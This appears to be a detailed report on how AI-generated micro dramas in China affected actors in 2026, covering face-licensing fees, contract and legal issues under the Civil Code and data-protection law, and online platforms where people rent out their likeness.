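Some performers had much less choice. gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026) cites a late August 2026 Financial Times report that actors had been told to provide voice recordings and detailed likeness data to keep their jobs, and then lost their jobs anyway. Tech Times UK's *Chinese Workers Are Being Forced to Create AI Versions of Themselves* (2026), which seems to draw on the same report, describes a well-known children's show host whose company pressed the host in April to approve a digital double. The host, who said "I was pretty much pinned against a wall," could agree or risk the company finding other actors who would.

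This is a single unnamed case from outside micro dramas, so it does not show how common the practice is. But the host risked losing a job by refusing, whereas Wang could ignore an offer from a stranger in a group chat and lose only the fee.

Gen-ai.news also says that labour disputes linked to AI in Chinese entertainment are rising, but gives no numbers. Some disputes may have little to do with AI. Shi, the extra in Zhengzhou, is still owed 800 yuan for work in December 2025, two months before Seedance 2.0 came out. The production company and his recruiter have disappeared. A slump probably makes such cases more common, and anyone counting disputes would need to separate unpaid wages from arguments over digital doubles.

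### AI and the other causes

There is direct evidence that AI replaced filmed work. Xu's producer made AI dramas from scripts that it could have filmed with actors. Wang Yushun, who now directs AI micro dramas as well as live-action ones, told The New York Times that he laid off live-action staff because demand had fallen steeply.

But actors also lost work because Hongguo changed what it paid for. Soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February, Hongguo began withdrawing guaranteed funding from many small and midsize live-action projects, Sixth Tone reports. According to a machine-written summary published with Caixin's story, ByteDance had put 2.5 billion yuan into the programme in 2025, an internal review found the incentives too broad, and Hongguo then set ambitious profit targets for 2026. If the summary is accurate, Hongguo had reasons to cut spending even without AI. Cheap AI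 serials made the decision much easier, because the app would not run short of new titles. Li Jiao'e also blames a major platform for raising its buying standards to weed out weaker shows.

Tighter budgets reduce actors' work even when a shoot goes ahead. Li Jun, who directs for the Zhengzhou company Zhoutu Culture, had about 200,000 yuan and three days to film a 100-minute drama in July. A year earlier, a similar drama would have had 300,000 yuan and seven or eight days. Zhoutu's output also fell from as many as 200 dramas a month to around 30. If its other shoots shrank as much as Li's, the company now has about 6 percent as many filming days as at its peak.

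Pay would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The boom drew in many people with no training, and companies signed actors in bulk to keep them from rivals. Luo Haoyu said everyone on set knew that 2025 was exceptional. A correction after the boom might have brought leads' pay back to the 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day they earned in 2023, but some offers are now far below that. A correction also doesn't explain why work stopped so suddenly in February, after Hengdian had been busy until the end of 2025.

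Platform money seems to have had a large effect of its own. ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan for live-action serials by May, and other platforms and regulators promised funding too. Live-action output recovered somewhat in the second quarter, even though AI tools had not gotten worse. It recovered partly because companies revived shelved projects. The China Netcasting Services Association put AI's share of releases for the quarter at 64 percent, but that number is hard to interpret. If total releases had stayed at the first-quarter level, the other 36 percent would be about 46,000 serials, more than all the micro dramas released in 2025. The association may have counted differently, or total releases may have fallen sharply.

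The most likely explanation is that Seedance 2.0 made it practical to replace filmed serials, and Hongguo's funding cuts made producers do it within weeks. If funding had been steadier, actors would probably still have lost work, but more slowly.

### Small teams and new jobs

Some AI dramas have not taken work from actors, because their makers could never have paid for a shoot. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery thriller about monsters. By mid-August it had three episodes, each with more than a million likes on Douyin, according to *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026). Hu Hai, one of the three, studied directing, but the team had been making short comedy videos because they were cheap. He said small teams had little chance of making high-quality film and television with a live-action crew.

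The makers of *The Inverse Zone* spent nearly two months designing the world, the characters and a consistent visual style. A typical episode then costs 4,000 to 5,000 yuan, or more than 10,000 if it has large-scale scenes or complex effects. People still handle the script, character development, cinematography and post-production. The series competes with filmed serials for viewers, but its makers would otherwise have made more comedy videos, so no cast in Hengdian lost work.

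AI production has also created jobs, mostly for people who can write prompts, edit and design. Hou Xiaohu, whose company makes AI dramas based on folk tales, has about a dozen employees. He said some have film backgrounds and others are simply "obsessed with A.I." Sixth Tone reports that Chen Hao worked in visual effects for nearly a decade before becoming a technical director at Qidian Interactive.

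These jobs are not very secure either. Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student in the eastern city of Jinan, founded a start-up that began focusing on AI production in April. Clients first paid his team 1,000 yuan per minute of finished video. He now accepts as little as 150 yuan per minute, which lowers the fee for a 120-minute drama from 120,000 yuan to 18,000. He blames the drop on a rush of newcomers and of middlemen who take a cut.

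At Zhoutu, at least, the new jobs are far fewer than the ones lost. Its AI studio has 50 people, while its full-time workforce has fallen from more than 500 to around 200. The company offered many of its directors the chance to switch to AI for about 30 percent less pay. Of roughly ten directors around Li Jun who had the choice, eight accepted. She refused because she prefers working with actors, cameras and lights. Switching is harder for actors. Du Guanru, a former actor, now directs AI remakes of live-action serials, but 虎嗅网 found that only a few of the actors trying to move behind the camera had succeeded.

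### Will live-action last?

Several people in the business expect human actors to keep a place in micro dramas. Yang, the actress who became a producer in March, told Tang that the format is following the path of China's low-budget web films of the mid-2010s, when formulaic productions flooded the market, platforms tightened their standards, and quality improved. McCarthy and Jiang report that filmed serials still appear in Hongguo's top ten alongside AI ones, so they still have an audience. Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, expects structural disruption for actors rather than immediate wholesale replacement.

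The same actors may not get this work, however. If platforms pay for fewer and better serials, they can choose from many unemployed performers, and the least established will struggle most. Junlin said that AI "absolutely can't replace a real person" but "might be able to replace me."

Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, is betting on cheap serials instead. He thinks AI has an advantage in showing immortals quarrelling in the sky, but not in showing a family row outside a village house. His company can film a family drama for less than 50,000 yuan, while the AI studio Jiangyou Culture spends 70,000 to 80,000 yuan on a title. However, one production firm told McCarthy and Jiang that it could make a 120-minute AI drama for 15,000. Filming can therefore survive at the bottom of the market, but only if producers pay actors very little, because the whole budget of such a serial is less than Kunxing paid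 one lead for a single day in 2025.

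## Chen Yilong's contract and the offers made to working actors

Little seems to be public about the contract Chen Yilong signed in August 2026. The main accounts of the trade do not give the studio's name, the fee, the length of the licence, the roles it allows or Chen's reasons for signing. Tang wrote in early September about two well-known actresses' licences from that July and August, but does not mention Chen.

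Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether Chen got a good deal. An actor who licenses his face may get 100 yuan for the use of three photographs, or a seven-figure sum with tight limits on use, as one retired star reportedly did. Offers to other working actors in 2026 are a better guide to what studios usually pay and what they want in return.

### Dai Zongqi's offer and the going rates

Dai Zongqi, the Hengdian actress who described Hongguo's near-monopoly, is 33. She has screen credits and a contract with a major production house, and until recently she could choose her scripts. In 2026, after weeks without a booking, she was offered 500 yuan by a casting director for a one-year licence to use her face in AI dramas. She wrote on the social app Xiaohongshu that this came to 42 yuan a month, or a little over one yuan a day. She asked her followers whether she should sell, and whether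 she would recognise herself on screen.

In June 朱 reported an almost identical offer to an actress given the pseudonym Lin Min. Lin Min also calculated the daily rate, and refused because she was afraid of not recognising herself. The two women may be the same person, so their stories should not count as separate evidence of a standard price. 快科技's *一年500元授权一张脸* (2026), a summary of press reports, also puts the usual price for a year at 500 yuan, but it may draw on the same case.

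A year's use of Dai's face would have cost less than one day of work by Cheng Qiao, who made 800 to 1,500 yuan a day during the boom, according to Caixin. The fee is also less than two days' pay at the 300 yuan a day that some Hengdian actors are now quoted for leading roles.

Other offers vary widely. 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), a Shanghai news site, interviewed a broker called Liubai, who began buying faces in March and whose main client is a large listed micro drama producer. It also interviewed Huangfu Moxi, a 30-year-old actress with a drama degree who has worked in films, long series and micro dramas. The table lists their figures with those from Tang and 朱.

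| What the buyer gets | Whose face | Fee (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in one drama | Actors answering a group-chat notice | 100 | 朱 |
| Use in one drama | Huangfu Moxi | 300 or 500 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Use in one drama | Wang Yuankai | 400, or 1,500 for a high-budget serial | 澎湃新闻 |
| Use in one drama | Unknown faces | 500–1,500 | Tang |
| Use in one drama | Lower-tier actors and influencers | 3,000–5,000 | Tang |
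| Perpetual use in one drama | Fifty people | 10,000 for all fifty | Tang |
| One year | Dai Zongqi | 500 | Tang |
| One year | Huangfu Moxi | 2,000 | 澎湃新闻 |
| One year, exclusive | Experienced actors | 20,000 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Exclusive use | Members of the public | 1,000–5,000 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Use for life | Mostly unknown faces | 500–1,500 | 朱 |

Actors ask for more than this when they set their own price. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster CCTV showing that professional actors may charge several thousand yuan and that some online listings reach 10,000. Actors may not get these prices, however. The actress Yu Shutian said in The Standard's *Action without actors* that production houses often respond to a four-figure quote with a three-figure offer.

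People who license their faces for life seem to get only about three times the fee for a single year. 澎湃新闻 found one recruitment notice offering 150 yuan for a year and another offering 500 yuan for life. Dai's 500 yuan a year and the top price of 1,500 yuan for a lifetime licence are in a similar ratio. The comparison is rough because the offers come from different buyers.

The director Chen Shi told 朱 that when artists sign with a company, their contracts may include likeness terms. Some sign for ten years, usually for base pay plus commission. Others license their faces only for particular projects, at a few hundred to about a thousand yuan each. 快科技 says the company contracts last one to ten years and describes the base pay as meagre. A newcomer who mainly wants an agent may hardly notice the likeness clause, but it could still apply long after their first few roles.

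### How much of AI's saving comes from the cast

The bundle of fifty faces costs 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan a face. The total is about what a very cheap shoot spends on real actors, since Yang's company budgets 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the whole cast on shoots that Hongguo's guarantee supports.

A studio that licenses faces one at a time could pay more than Yang does. At Tang's rate of 500 to 1,500 yuan per face, the faces alone for a serial with 25 characters would cost 12,500 to 37,500 yuan. At the 100 yuan offered in the group-chat notice, they would cost 2,500 yuan. This may be why studios offer so little for supporting characters.

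Most of the saving from AI must therefore come from costs other than the cast. If Yang's shoot costs 300,000 yuan and an AI studio makes a similar serial for 100,000, the saving is 200,000. Even if the AI studio pays nothing for faces, doing without a live cast accounts for only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan of that, or 5 to 10 percent. If it buys the bundle, it saves at most 10,000 yuan on the cast, or 5 percent of the total saving.

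Pipi, a producer who is moving from filmed serials to AI, told 澎湃新闻 that AI also saves money on crew wages, sets, moves between locations, costumes and make-up. Xiong Binghui, who runs the Beijing technology company Kemeng Intelligence, told The Standard that AI cuts costs by 70 to 80 percent and production time from two months to under two weeks. On a shoot like Yang's, paying less for actors' faces cannot account for a cost saving of that size.

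At the 70,000 yuan a day that Kunxing paid in 2025, a lead actor would cost 280,000 yuan for even a four-day shoot. Replacing that actor with a face licensed for 500 yuan would save a lot, but the studio would lose the fans who came to see the star.

At the other extreme, the fifty-face bundle would use two-thirds of the 15,000-yuan budget that one AI production firm described to McCarthy and Jiang. A studio with so small a budget has good reason to reuse a few faces or generate new ones from a prompt.

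Studios still pay for faces partly because they fear complaints. Xiong Shihao, who finds work for actors and models, told 澎湃新闻 that some companies buy likeness rights at very low prices to avoid being found to infringe. A cheap licence with broad, vague wording serves that purpose well.

### What the contract should settle

Both the studio and the actor need to know what the studio may make with the actor's face. The Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* asks whether permission for one advertisement could lead to the same facial model appearing in a hundred, or to the face being aged or sexualised. The safest clause limits use of the face to a named serial and role. Wang, a Guangzhou lawyer who handles economic disputes, told Tang that contracts should also prohibit pornography, false advertising and illegal material, and specify who is liable for breaches and how much they must pay.

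Zhang Xiaomei, a partner at the Guangdong law firm Zhiheng, told Zhu that actors should check whether the company needs fresh permission for derivative works. Otherwise, a studio might treat a sequel as part of the original project. Wang also recommends settling who owns the copyright. If the studio owns the finished character, it may believe it can use that character anywhere, even though the face still belongs to the actor.

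The length of the licence is easier to negotiate if the contract sets separate time limits for making a serial and for showing it. A studio reasonably wants to keep a finished drama online for years, because it may go on earning money, but it doesn't need permission to generate new scenes for that long. An actor could allow the studio six months to make a serial and set no fixed limit on showing it. The fifty-face bundle is perpetual but covers only one drama, so it is much narrower than a lifetime licence for any production.

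An exclusive licence should cost the buyer more, because the actor cannot sell the same face to another company. The 20,000 yuan a year that Liubai quotes for an experienced actor equals four to seven single-drama licences at 3,000 to 5,000 yuan each, so it could be a fair price for someone who expects fewer offers than that. A clause that gives one company exclusive use of an actor's "image" could also cover filmed roles, since filming an actor uses their image too. The 100-yuan notice that 朱 saw avoided this problem by promising that actors could still take other micro drama work.

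快科技 reports that many contracts allow sublicensing, which lets the buyer pass the permission to someone else. It also reports that a face can reach a third party who uses it in illegal content. Alona, a foreign actress in Chinese micro dramas, has refused to license her face because she fears this kind of misuse.

Liubai, a broker, collects pictures of a person from the front, side and back and passes them to the producer. If the producer is interested, Liubai asks for a photograph of the person holding their identity card, then sends a contract. AI dramas have already used faces he bought, but he does not know which ones. An actor who wants to check would have to ask the studio, so the contract should at least name the studio and forbid it from passing the face on without written consent.

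The right to approve roles is probably the hardest term for a little-known actor to get. Some contracts that Huangfu saw gave the dates, the project and the role, but she could read only a synopsis. She did not sign, partly because a studio might cast her as a villain and damage her image. Zhang warns that companies may exploit newcomers' eagerness by getting them to give up any say over the role or the plot. Xiong Shihao has also seen companies promise to respect an actor's right to know how they use the actor's face, though the contract did not require them to tell the actor.

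It would be impractical for actors to approve every shot when a serial needs hundreds of generated clips. Approving a character description and any scene with nudity, sexual violence or a real product would take far less time and prevent much of the harm they worry about.

A share of revenue can be worth more than a fixed fee if the drama becomes a hit. Zhu's source Lin Min said that few people choose a lifetime buyout and that more prefer a share of each drama's income. But the contract has to state whose income the actor shares and how the actor can check it. A 1 percent share of the studio's receipts equals a 500-yuan fee only if the receipts reach 50,000 yuan. If "revenue" means profit, a studio that reports high computing costs may owe the actor nothing.

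Neither lawyer's advice covers deletion, which matters as soon as a licence ends. The studio may hold the photographs, recordings of facial expressions, a finished character in its digital library and an approved face on ByteDance's system. If only the original photographs are deleted, the rest remains usable. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people withdraw consent and request deletion, but an actor is in a much stronger position if the contract lists each item to be deleted and sets a deadline.

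Ordinary deals fall far short of these recommendations, as Dai's experience shows. A director who wanted to license her face gave her a boilerplate agreement and refused to let her review the terms further. She told Tang that actors "are expected to just trust" that nobody will misuse their faces, and that they have to discover any misuse themselves. Few actors at her level can afford a lawyer, and advice on a 500-yuan contract could easily cost more than the contract pays.

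### Whether a perpetual licence can last

Some buyers advertise a "buyout" of an actor's portrait right. They cannot buy the right, because the Civil Code treats it as a personality right, which nobody may give up, transfer or inherit. A buyer can only get permission to use the likeness, and two articles of the code limit how that permission works.

If the parties disagree about what a licence's terms on using the likeness mean, Article 1021 requires the interpretation that favours the person whose likeness it is. Suppose a contract allows use in "an AI drama and related promotion", and the studio puts the character in an advertisement for a diet tea that sponsors the serial. The studio says this is related promotion, while the actor says the phrase covers only trailers and posters. If both readings are reasonable, the actor should win.

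Wang told Tang that "a single vague clause can make a face permanently available". This overstates the legal danger, because Article 1021 should make vague wording count against the studio. The claim is more accurate in practice, since the article helps only actors who find the misuse and pursue a dispute. The article also does little against a clause that is broad but clear. An actor who agreed to "any advertisement for any product" would struggle to argue that this excludes diet tea.

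Under Article 1022, if the contract sets no term for the licence, or an unclear one, either side may end it at any time with reasonable notice. If the term is clear, the actor may still end the licence early with reasonable notice, but needs a legitimate reason. The actor must also compensate the studio for any resulting losses, unless the actor was not responsible for that reason.

How an actor can end a "perpetual" licence depends on whether a court thinks that word sets a term. An actor would argue that a licence without an end date has no term, so reasonable notice is enough. The studio would answer that "perpetual" is a clear term, so the actor must give a legitimate reason. The actor's argument seems better, because the studio's reading would bring a lifetime licence close to the transfer that the code forbids. Article 1021 may also help the actor if the court accepts that the wording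 is ambiguous. But neither article mentions perpetual licences, and a court could reasonably side with the studio.

If it did, the actor's reason would matter a great deal. Misuse of the face in pornography would be a strong reason to end the licence, and since the studio caused the problem, the actor should not have to compensate it. Regret about a low fee would be a much weaker reason. An actor might also want to leave because a film role requires a clean record with AI, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat that.

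Compensation could be far larger than the licence fee. If ending a 500-yuan licence forced a studio to abandon a serial that had cost 100,000 yuan, the studio's loss could be 200 times the fee. The studio could reduce that loss by replacing the face, which AI makes easier than reshooting with a new actor. Article 1022 also does not settle whether a finished serial must be withdrawn when the licence ends, which is another reason to have separate terms for making the serial and showing it.

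### A US licence and union rules

In November 2026 a micro drama startup licensed an actor's digital likeness. *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (gen-ai.news, 2026) presents the deal as a possible template for Hollywood. Such a company trains a generative model on the actor's appearance, then makes content without the actor on set. The actor gets passive income, which brokers in China also promise. Deletion matters more when a company trains a model on one person, because it can keep generating the face from the model after deleting the photographs.

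The US performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on digital replicas in its 2023 film and television contract, which ran until June 2026. Producers had to give performers a reasonably specific description of how a replica would be used and get their consent. If a producer hired an actor, made a replica and used it for scenes the actor had not filmed, the producer had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

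Under the same rule, an actor in Hengdian with a four-day role at 800 to 1,500 yuan a day would earn 3,200 to 6,000 yuan, compared with 500 to 1,500 for an unknown face in one AI drama. However, most Chinese studios build the character from photographs without hiring the actor for the production. For replicas made that way, the 2023 contract still required consent but set no minimum fee and left the amount to negotiation. The rules also bound only producers covered by the union's contract. Chinese actors would gain more from the requirement to describe the use, because permission is often vague in the offers they describe.

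### The argument over selling

Liu, a 35-year-old casting agent in Shanghai who works with both live-action and AI companies, thinks newcomers should license their faces now. "Sell first, earn first," he told Tang. Newcomers have few roles to lose, and he expects prices to drop once studios have enough faces, so those who wait may be paid less. He advises established actors to be careful because they may lose filmed roles with each licence.

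Prices did not clearly fall between June and September. Chen Shi quoted a few hundred to about a thousand yuan per drama in June, and Tang's range in September was 500 to 1,500. Because these figures come from different people, prices may still have fallen slightly. Even if Liu is right about where prices are going, that is a reason for an actor to license their face for one or two dramas now, but not for life, since a lifetime licence stops the actor from benefiting if a later role makes the face valuable.

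Xing Tang, a newcomer who works as an extra in Hengdian, finds the money tempting but worries about losing her chance at stardom. "I can't become a star by selling my face to AI," she told Tang. Her concern makes financial sense even if stardom is unlikely. Wang Yuankai told 澎湃新闻 that the top 10 or 20 actors on Hongguo still earn tens of thousands of yuan a day. At 20,000 yuan a day, a one-in-forty chance of losing one day's work is an expected loss of 500 yuan, as much as a cheap lifetime licence pays.

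Liu also hopes that an AI character will become famous and bring advertising and acting offers to the person who licensed the face. Liubai makes a similar case to new actors, but he earns his living by signing them. Li Xin, who works for an AI drama company in Hangzhou, told Zhu that some actors hope a familiar face will help them get parts later.

This is possible, but unlikely when most cheaply bought faces go to extras. Pipi's company does use licensed faces for important roles, but she said the licensors may not be credited. She sees this as an advantage because a scandal involving the licensor then threatens the drama less. If the actor isn't credited, a casting director may never learn whose face it was. An actor who accepts a low fee for exposure should therefore insist on a credit and on an on-screen face close enough to their own to be recognised.

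Other actors refuse to license their faces at all. Lawrence, a foreign actor in Chinese micro dramas, calls his face his core asset and adds clauses to his acting contracts prohibiting its use in AI. A fashion worker who has refused to license her face told 澎湃新闻 that actors earn an audience's trust through performance, and that licensing a face hands that trust to an algorithm.

Pipi takes almost the opposite view of performance, saying that with AI, looking right for a part is enough. She remembers an actor with a large following who needed 25 takes for one shot, and many people who looked perfect for a part but could not act. The change creates an opportunity for people with no training but is bad for trained actors, because the studio no longer pays for the skill that sets them apart.

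Refusing gives an actor control over their own face, but it probably does little for actors' employment. A studio that cannot license Dai can buy fifty other faces for 10,000 yuan or generate one from a prompt. Dai compares the trade to "a vegetable market without price controls", where sellers keep undercutting one another. Actors could resist this better by agreeing on minimum fees and terms, but buyers can still turn to students and retirees who do not depend on acting for a living. According to Liubai, some small companies hand out eggs at village entrances and pay older residents a few hundred yuan each to sign and be photographed.

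Huangfu's position is a sensible compromise. She would license her face if the price were right and the contract spelled everything out, but only step by step, without a commitment of several years. Pipi, who is on the buying side, also opposes buyouts because nobody knows how far AI will develop. If a licence covers one named role and doesn't let the buyer pass the face on, the actor can still refuse the next offer.

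Licensing is unlikely to replace an acting income. An unknown actor would need four to ten licences a month at Tang's rates to earn the monthly 5,000 yuan that Luo Haoyu was making after his work dried up. Liubai had signed only a few people in three months. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) reported in October that companies were promising high income quickly, but people who had licensed their faces through them gained little financially.

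## Platforms where anyone can list a face for hire

Brokers like Liubai sign people up one at a time. Since spring 2026, several Chinese companies have instead run online catalogues where anyone can list their face and producers can search the listings. Two of the best documented are ActID, in Shenzhen, and New Claw, in Chengdu. A third, Mirafans, claims more than 10,000 registered users and 3,000 likenesses, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *人脸生意经再调查* (2026).

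Most English-language figures on ActID come from Rest of World, a technology news site. The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces* cites Rest of World's report that ActID launched in March and that such platforms pay $15 to $700 for a face. PCWPlus' *Kínában már bárki bérbe adhatja az arcát AI-sorozatokhoz* reports that ActID had about 800 users by late July, about 300 of whom had agreed to let AI productions use their likeness. They included extras, influencers and people who had never acted. Southern Metropolis Daily dates the official launch to 20 May, so the March version may have been a trial.

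### From photograph to catalogue

New users of New Claw enter their name, identity number and phone number, and the platform checks that all three belong to the same person. They then pass a liveness check, sign a consent form for sensitive information, fill in a profile and book a photo session. By October New Claw had 14 photo sites in 11 cities. Other platforms let people upload their own pictures, usually close-ups from the front and side, and full-length shots from the front, side and back.

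Users next choose which uses to permit. On New Claw, they can accept or refuse villains, death scenes, intimate scenes, revealing clothing, and comedy that makes them look ugly or ridiculous. When Southern Metropolis Daily looked through the listings, quite a few people, young and old, had refused death scenes. Another platform lets users rule out only whole industries, such as medicine, finance, catering, and entertainment, so they know little about the roles they might end up playing.

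New Claw works much like an online shop. Once a face has a price, a producer can license it immediately or add it to a basket. After the producer pays, the licensor gets a text message and has 24 hours to accept. The producer can access the picture files once the licensor accepts, and gets a full refund if the licensor refuses or doesn't answer.

The price and length of a licence depend on the use. Licences for advertising and still modelling last two years, while a licence for a drama or game is permanent but covers only one title. One performer's face, listed at 6,000 yuan, cost 10,000 yuan to license for a drama or game.

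钛媒体's *AI货架上的人脸，100元到10000元* describes how a licensor called Chu Ting opened a 15-second sample and saw her own face on a poised professional in office clothes, walking around a classroom with her sleeves rolled up. Everything about the woman except her face seemed strange to Chu.

### Advertised and actual earnings

In October, a claim spread on Chinese social media that a bank clerk had made nearly 2,500 yuan in three days by "selling" their face, according to China.com's *“卖脸兼职”悄然走红* (2026). CCTV reported that month that an ordinary person gets about 100 yuan for each short video, and that some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan. Both are far below the 10,000 yuan at the top of the range for professional actors. IT之家's *AI 短剧爆发带火“人脸授权”，普通人数字肖像价格约每部 100 元* (2026), which draws on an earlier CCTV report, also gives a price of about 100 yuan, but for a whole drama.

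Platforms keep about 30 percent of each fee, so the clerk would have needed seven bookings in three days at 500 yuan each, or 35 at 100 yuan. The table shows how many bookings a person would need to make 3,000 yuan a month, well below the 5,000 that the actor Luo Haoyu was earning after most of his work disappeared.

| Price per booking (yuan) | Licensor's share after 30 percent commission (yuan) | Bookings needed per month |
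|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 43 |
| 500 | 350 | 9 |
| 1,000 (Mirafans' reference price for a drama) | 700 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 1 |

Hardly anyone seems to get bookings at that rate. By late July, 300 people had agreed to license their faces through ActID, and it had placed about ten of them in two AI series. For all 300 to make 3,000 yuan a month at 500 yuan a booking, ActID would have to arrange 1,800 bookings a month, even if it took no commission.

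PCWPlus reports that producers paid 99 to 500 yuan (about 15 to 74 dollars) per episode for these faces. At that rate, using a face in every episode of a 60-episode serial would cost 5,940 to 30,000 yuan. The upper figure is more than a third of what the studio Jiangyou Culture spends on a whole title. But ActID's catalogue lists prices per licence, usually in the hundreds of yuan, so the reported fee may cover a whole drama rather than one episode.

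Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin, licensed her face through ActID in May. She told Sixth Tone in October that buyers typically offer 500 to 1,000 yuan to use a face commercially, but that no studio had asked for hers. Members of the platforms' user groups made similar complaints, and some said they had received no orders since uploading their pictures. People with no orders are more likely to complain, but Liu Xiao, ActID's founder, also admitted to Southern Metropolis Daily that producers' demand "really isn't high".

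Yan Ziqi, a campus influencer with several hundred thousand followers, uploaded his likeness to Mirafans in July and got a new job through it in early September, which was still under way a month later. His following may have helped, since a head of AI production surnamed Zheng told CCTV that companies mainly want celebrities and short-drama influencers. CCTV also found that better image generators have reduced the need for real faces as references, so producers are more likely to pay for a face when it suits a particular character.

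An unusual face may therefore have a better chance than a conventionally attractive one. An employee of one platform told Beijing Daily that the platform wanted distinctive features more than resemblance to a star (*“卖脸”容易注销难*, 2026). On one platform with 279 faces, the highest asking price was 6,000 yuan, for an elderly man's face. But 231 of the faces, or 83 percent, were listed at exactly 500 yuan, and people earn nothing from a listing unless someone hires them. In November, 钛媒体's *300 元卖掉你的脸，下一秒就成为 AI 短剧主角* put the going price at 300 yuan.

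### The Beijing News investigation

In September 2026, Beijing News reporters posed as buyers and then as sellers on ActID, New Claw and a smaller service, Huimeng Xingxiang. Their report, *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), found faces offered for 50 to 10,000 yuan, with most in the hundreds. A few people on ActID asked 99,999 yuan per use, and the site did not indicate whether these were test entries or unfinished listings.

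The reporters logged in to ActID as producers and could filter people by sex, style and age. Each profile had watermarked photographs, a price, the roles the person would not play and the number of previous jobs. ActID asked for proof of identity only when the reporters tried to sign a deal, and an individual could use an identity card. A week earlier, Beijing Daily had quoted Liu as saying that only companies ActID had verified could see the catalogue. Unless ActID changed its rules that week, the catalogue was more open than Liu claimed.

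The platform Huimeng Xingxiang listed 132 people, mostly from Douyin and Xiaohongshu, at 100 to 5,000 yuan each. Buyers had to contact a salesperson on the messaging app WeChat to proceed. The service said people set their own prices, and these had little to do with follower count. One person with 464,000 followers asked for 500 yuan, while another with 154,000 asked for 2,000. One fee covers unlimited appearances in a single drama, and the person licensing their face helps promote it for no extra pay.

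Some of the service's portraits showed obvious signs of AI generation. A short-drama producer who spoke to the reporters wondered whether these "real actors" existed or whether someone had taken another person's photographs. The service replied that it had used AI to produce matching front, side and back views, and that it held identity details and signed agreements for everyone. The doubt is serious for buyers because they are paying largely for the assurance that a real person has consented.

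All three platforms said they had completed deals or had projects under way, but the reporters found few finished works in public. The projects may not have been publicised, or may never have gone ahead. Beijing News concluded that demand for faces used with proper permission was still unproven.

The reporters also filtered ActID's catalogue by age and found three minors, two aged 16 and one aged 17, whose profiles listed the kinds of role they preferred. New Claw and Huimeng Xingxiang did not show ages, so the reporters could not tell whether they listed minors too. Recruiters outside the platforms also accept teenagers. One agency told Beijing Daily, for *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”* (2026), that it accepted people as young as 15 if a guardian signed for them.

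### What the agreements allow

Beijing News found that the agreements favoured the platforms. Beijing Daily, whose reporter registered with four platforms, gives examples of how they do so.

Under one agreement, users approve a "white list" of scenes in advance and cannot refuse requests that fall within it. The detailed list includes villains such as gangsters, spies and people having affairs, and death scenes such as suicide, self-harm and playing a corpse. Users can still refuse some medical and financial content, pornography, violence and false advertising.

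Someone who ticks "villain" to get more work may therefore have no say over which villain their face is used for. Beijing Daily does not name the platform, but the categories closely resemble New Claw's. If it was New Claw, the 24-hour confirmation may have protected people less than it appeared to. On 8 October New Claw said that every new project, use or user needs fresh permission, and that a licence does not cover sequels or spin-offs.

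Another clause makes users guarantee that the platform offers the lowest price for their face anywhere online. The platform may change that price without compensating them. If it cuts the price from 500 yuan to 300, the user earns less from each booking there and also cannot accept 250 from a studio that approaches them directly. The price guarantee and a ban on private deals continue until the agreement ends, even if the user's photographs are removed from the catalogue.

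Ending the agreement can be difficult too. Several agreements allowed users to apply to close their accounts, but the reporter found no clear option to do so on any of the four platforms. One platform had not answered a support request by the time the article came out. It listed no phone number and gave its address as "Chaoyang District, Beijing, xxx".

### The platforms' case for consent

The platforms argue that people's faces are already at risk, so it is better to offer studios a legal way to use them. ActID promotes its service as free insurance for a person's likeness. Wang Jinlin joined mainly for this protection, hoping the system would flag unauthorised use and make creators ask her first.

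Some studios license faces to avoid complaints. An editor at an AI drama studio told Beijing Daily that a studio can lose several million yuan or more in advertising if a serial is taken down after a complaint.

Liu says the industry's biggest weakness is that nobody can trace a face from the original photograph to the finished drama. To address this, ActID separates joining the catalogue from accepting a job. Users verify their identity, consent to the handling of sensitive information, and confirm which pictures the platform holds. ActID then issues a "digital actor certificate", which does not let any studio use the face. For each job, the producer signs a purchase agreement and the licensor decides whether to accept the project. ActID issues the licence only after the producer has met the payment terms and the project has passed any necessary review.

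Mirafans also records the purpose, duration, territory and revenue share of each licence, and says that the people licensing their faces have final approval of the content. New Claw says its licences do not permit model training. Many people get worse terms elsewhere. Recruiters in chat groups offered ordinary people about 200 yuan for a year, and often wanted a photograph without make-up before sending any contract.

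The claims about catching misuse are harder to accept. A platform employee told Beijing Daily that the platform embeds a "hash fingerprint" in facial features to help trace suspected copies. An ordinary hash, a short code computed from a file, changes completely if anyone alters the file. Even a version that tolerates small edits is unlikely to match a photograph with a newly generated scene. Face recognition could find a close double but might miss a blended face.

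Liu says it is possible to trace whether a blended face was made from a particular person's face. That would be much easier with the studio's records than with the finished video alone. A studio that takes a picture from social media leaves no such records on the platform. Joining the platform can therefore help someone prove that they did not license a particular use, but it cannot stop others from copying their face.

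### Facial data and consent

China's Personal Information Protection Law governs facial data separately from the portrait right. A studio with a valid licence to show someone's likeness can still break this law by mishandling their photographs.

Article 28 classifies biometric information, including facial data, as sensitive because a leak or misuse can easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. It also covers all personal information about children under 14. A company may process sensitive information only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and strictly protects the information.

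Dai Yue and Zhou Fan, of the law firm Hairun Tianrui, told Beijing News that the company must get the person's separate consent, so a general agreement to its terms of service is not enough. They said the company must also explain why it needs the data and how the processing may affect the person. A parent or other guardian must consent for a child under 14.

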